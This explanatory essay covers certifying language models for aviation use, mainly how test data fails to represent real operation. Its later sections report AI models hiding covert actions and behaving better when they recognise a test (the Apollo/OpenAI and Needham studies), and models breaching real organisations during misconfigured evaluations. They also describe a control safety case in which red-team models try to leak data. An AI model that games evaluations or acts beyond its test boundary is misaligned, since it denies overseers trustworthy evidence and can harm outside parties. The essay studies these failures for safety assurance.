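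Suppose an airline wants a language model to sort safety notices for pilots into ten categories, such as "runway closed". The supplier doesn't disclose the training data. For RU-01, the supplier has no ODD for sorting notices, so the airline has nothing to compare with its own. For RU-03, the airline can't remove the model's ability to write poems or computer code, because the same weights produce all its outputs. But it can add a simple program that rejects any output other than the ten categories.

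The airline can estimate the model's error rate even though the supplier hasn't disclosed the training data. If it tests the model on 10,000 independent notices, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. However, the airline can't check whether the training data included the test notices. Suppose 40% of them were included, and the model gets 0.1% of those wrong but 3% of new ones. The test would give an error rate of 1.84%, while the rate in service would be 3%. The airline could avoid this by testing the model only on notices issued after the supplier finished training it. It would also have to make sure that the supplier doesn't replace the model without telling anyone.

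Widening the model's use creates problems that more testing doesn't solve. If the airline lets crews ask the model any question, there is no agreed list of parameters for the ODD. The team could list topics, languages and phases of flight, but two questions that match on all three could still differ greatly in difficulty. As in reinforcement learning, the system would also influence its own inputs, because crews will ask more of the questions it seems to answer well. This would make the target distribution unstable.

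According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. It places artificial general intelligence outside what regulators can currently certify. This suggests that EASA wants to restrict what a general model does in the aircraft rather than ask applicants to show coverage of everything the model could do.

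### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can also be unrepresentative because a capable language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an invented company, and behave better than it would in real use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consider written rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding important information, then tested them in scenarios unlike those in training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

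However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In an experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the failure rate in the test is

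f_test = a · f_aware + (1 − a) · f_unaware

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and the measured failure rate is 0.4%:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 40% |

The correction is small if the share is 20%, but it grows quickly as the share approaches 100%. The real share may be much higher than 20%, because written reasoning reveals only the awareness that a model puts into words.

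*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise evaluations, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A model that can recognise a test when asked could behave differently during one, though it won't necessarily do so.

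EASA suggests using a discriminator to check datasets. A model that can reliably tell tests from real use works like that discriminator, and by that standard the tests are not representative of real use. This could happen even if all the ODD parameters matched, because the model may be reacting to something nobody listed, such as the testers' writing style.

One remedy is to test the model on real inputs without using its outputs. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows such "shadow operations". This would work well for sorting notices, because the model would receive the same notices as in service. It works less well for an agent, because its actions have no effect. If an air traffic control agent recommended a left turn but the human controller chose a right turn, the agent would see the aircraft turn right. It would never see the consequences of its own decisions, and a capable model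 might notice that nobody was following them.

### When the test domain was not the real one

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April and involved two named models and an internal one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

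Cybersecurity evaluations normally use targets that the testers have set up for the purpose. Here, the models acted on real systems outside the domain that the testers had assumed.

A coverage check on the tasks might not have revealed the mistake. Testers could describe every task by its difficulty, the available tools and the type of target, and include tasks for every combination, without having a parameter for whether the models could reach outside systems. The missing factor was an ordinary one, like snow in the runway example. A team could have checked it directly, but only if someone had treated the test's isolation as a claim that needed evidence.

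Testing an agent is also riskier than testing the runway detector, which only outputs numbers and so can be tried safely in the most dangerous conditions. An agent takes actions, and if its isolation fails, the search for rare failures can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Does restricting the use solve the problem?

Some safety engineers think established methods can be extended to general-purpose models. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AMLAS, propose one approach for the whole system, whether its model is narrow or general. They argue that safety depends on context, so developers should look at the hazards of a particular use, including new ones that come from the model's advanced capabilities.

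EASA takes a similar position in its September 2026 conference paper. It asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should *not* be used for. The evidence it asks for also depends on how far people rely on the output. An AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output.

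How much evidence developers need about training data depends on how thoroughly users can check a system's output. AVweb describes two finalists in a competition at an EASA conference. One is a tool for engineers who work on certification, and the other is a system that helps crews compare options. If an engineer checks every statement the tool produces, its training data hardly matter. A crew in an emergency has less time to check the options, so the second system's developers would need much more evidence, even though the pilot makes the final decision.

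However, a restriction only helps if something enforces it. For the notice sorter, a few lines of conventional code can reject any output outside the ten categories. An agent that can run programs and send messages has far more ways to leave its intended domain. The developer can tell the agent to stay within that domain or try to isolate it, but must then show that this works. Given Schoen and colleagues' results, ordinary test performance is weak evidence that it does, because the agent may follow the restriction mainly when it recognises a test.

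*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak sensitive information. The developer tests the safeguards around the agent rather than sampling its normal behaviour. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds models that try as hard as they can to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. If the safeguards hold, it matters less whether the real agent behaved well because it recognised a test.

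With this approach, the developer doesn't have to list every situation the agent might meet, but still needs a representative test. The developer has to show that the red team brought out the model's full abilities, and that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test environment. The second claim still depends on how closely the test resembles reality, but it should be easier to support than a claim about everything a general-purpose agent might encounter, because it concerns a limited set of safeguards that engineers can inspect. However, Anthropic's disclosure shows that even the boundary of a test environment can be wrong for months.
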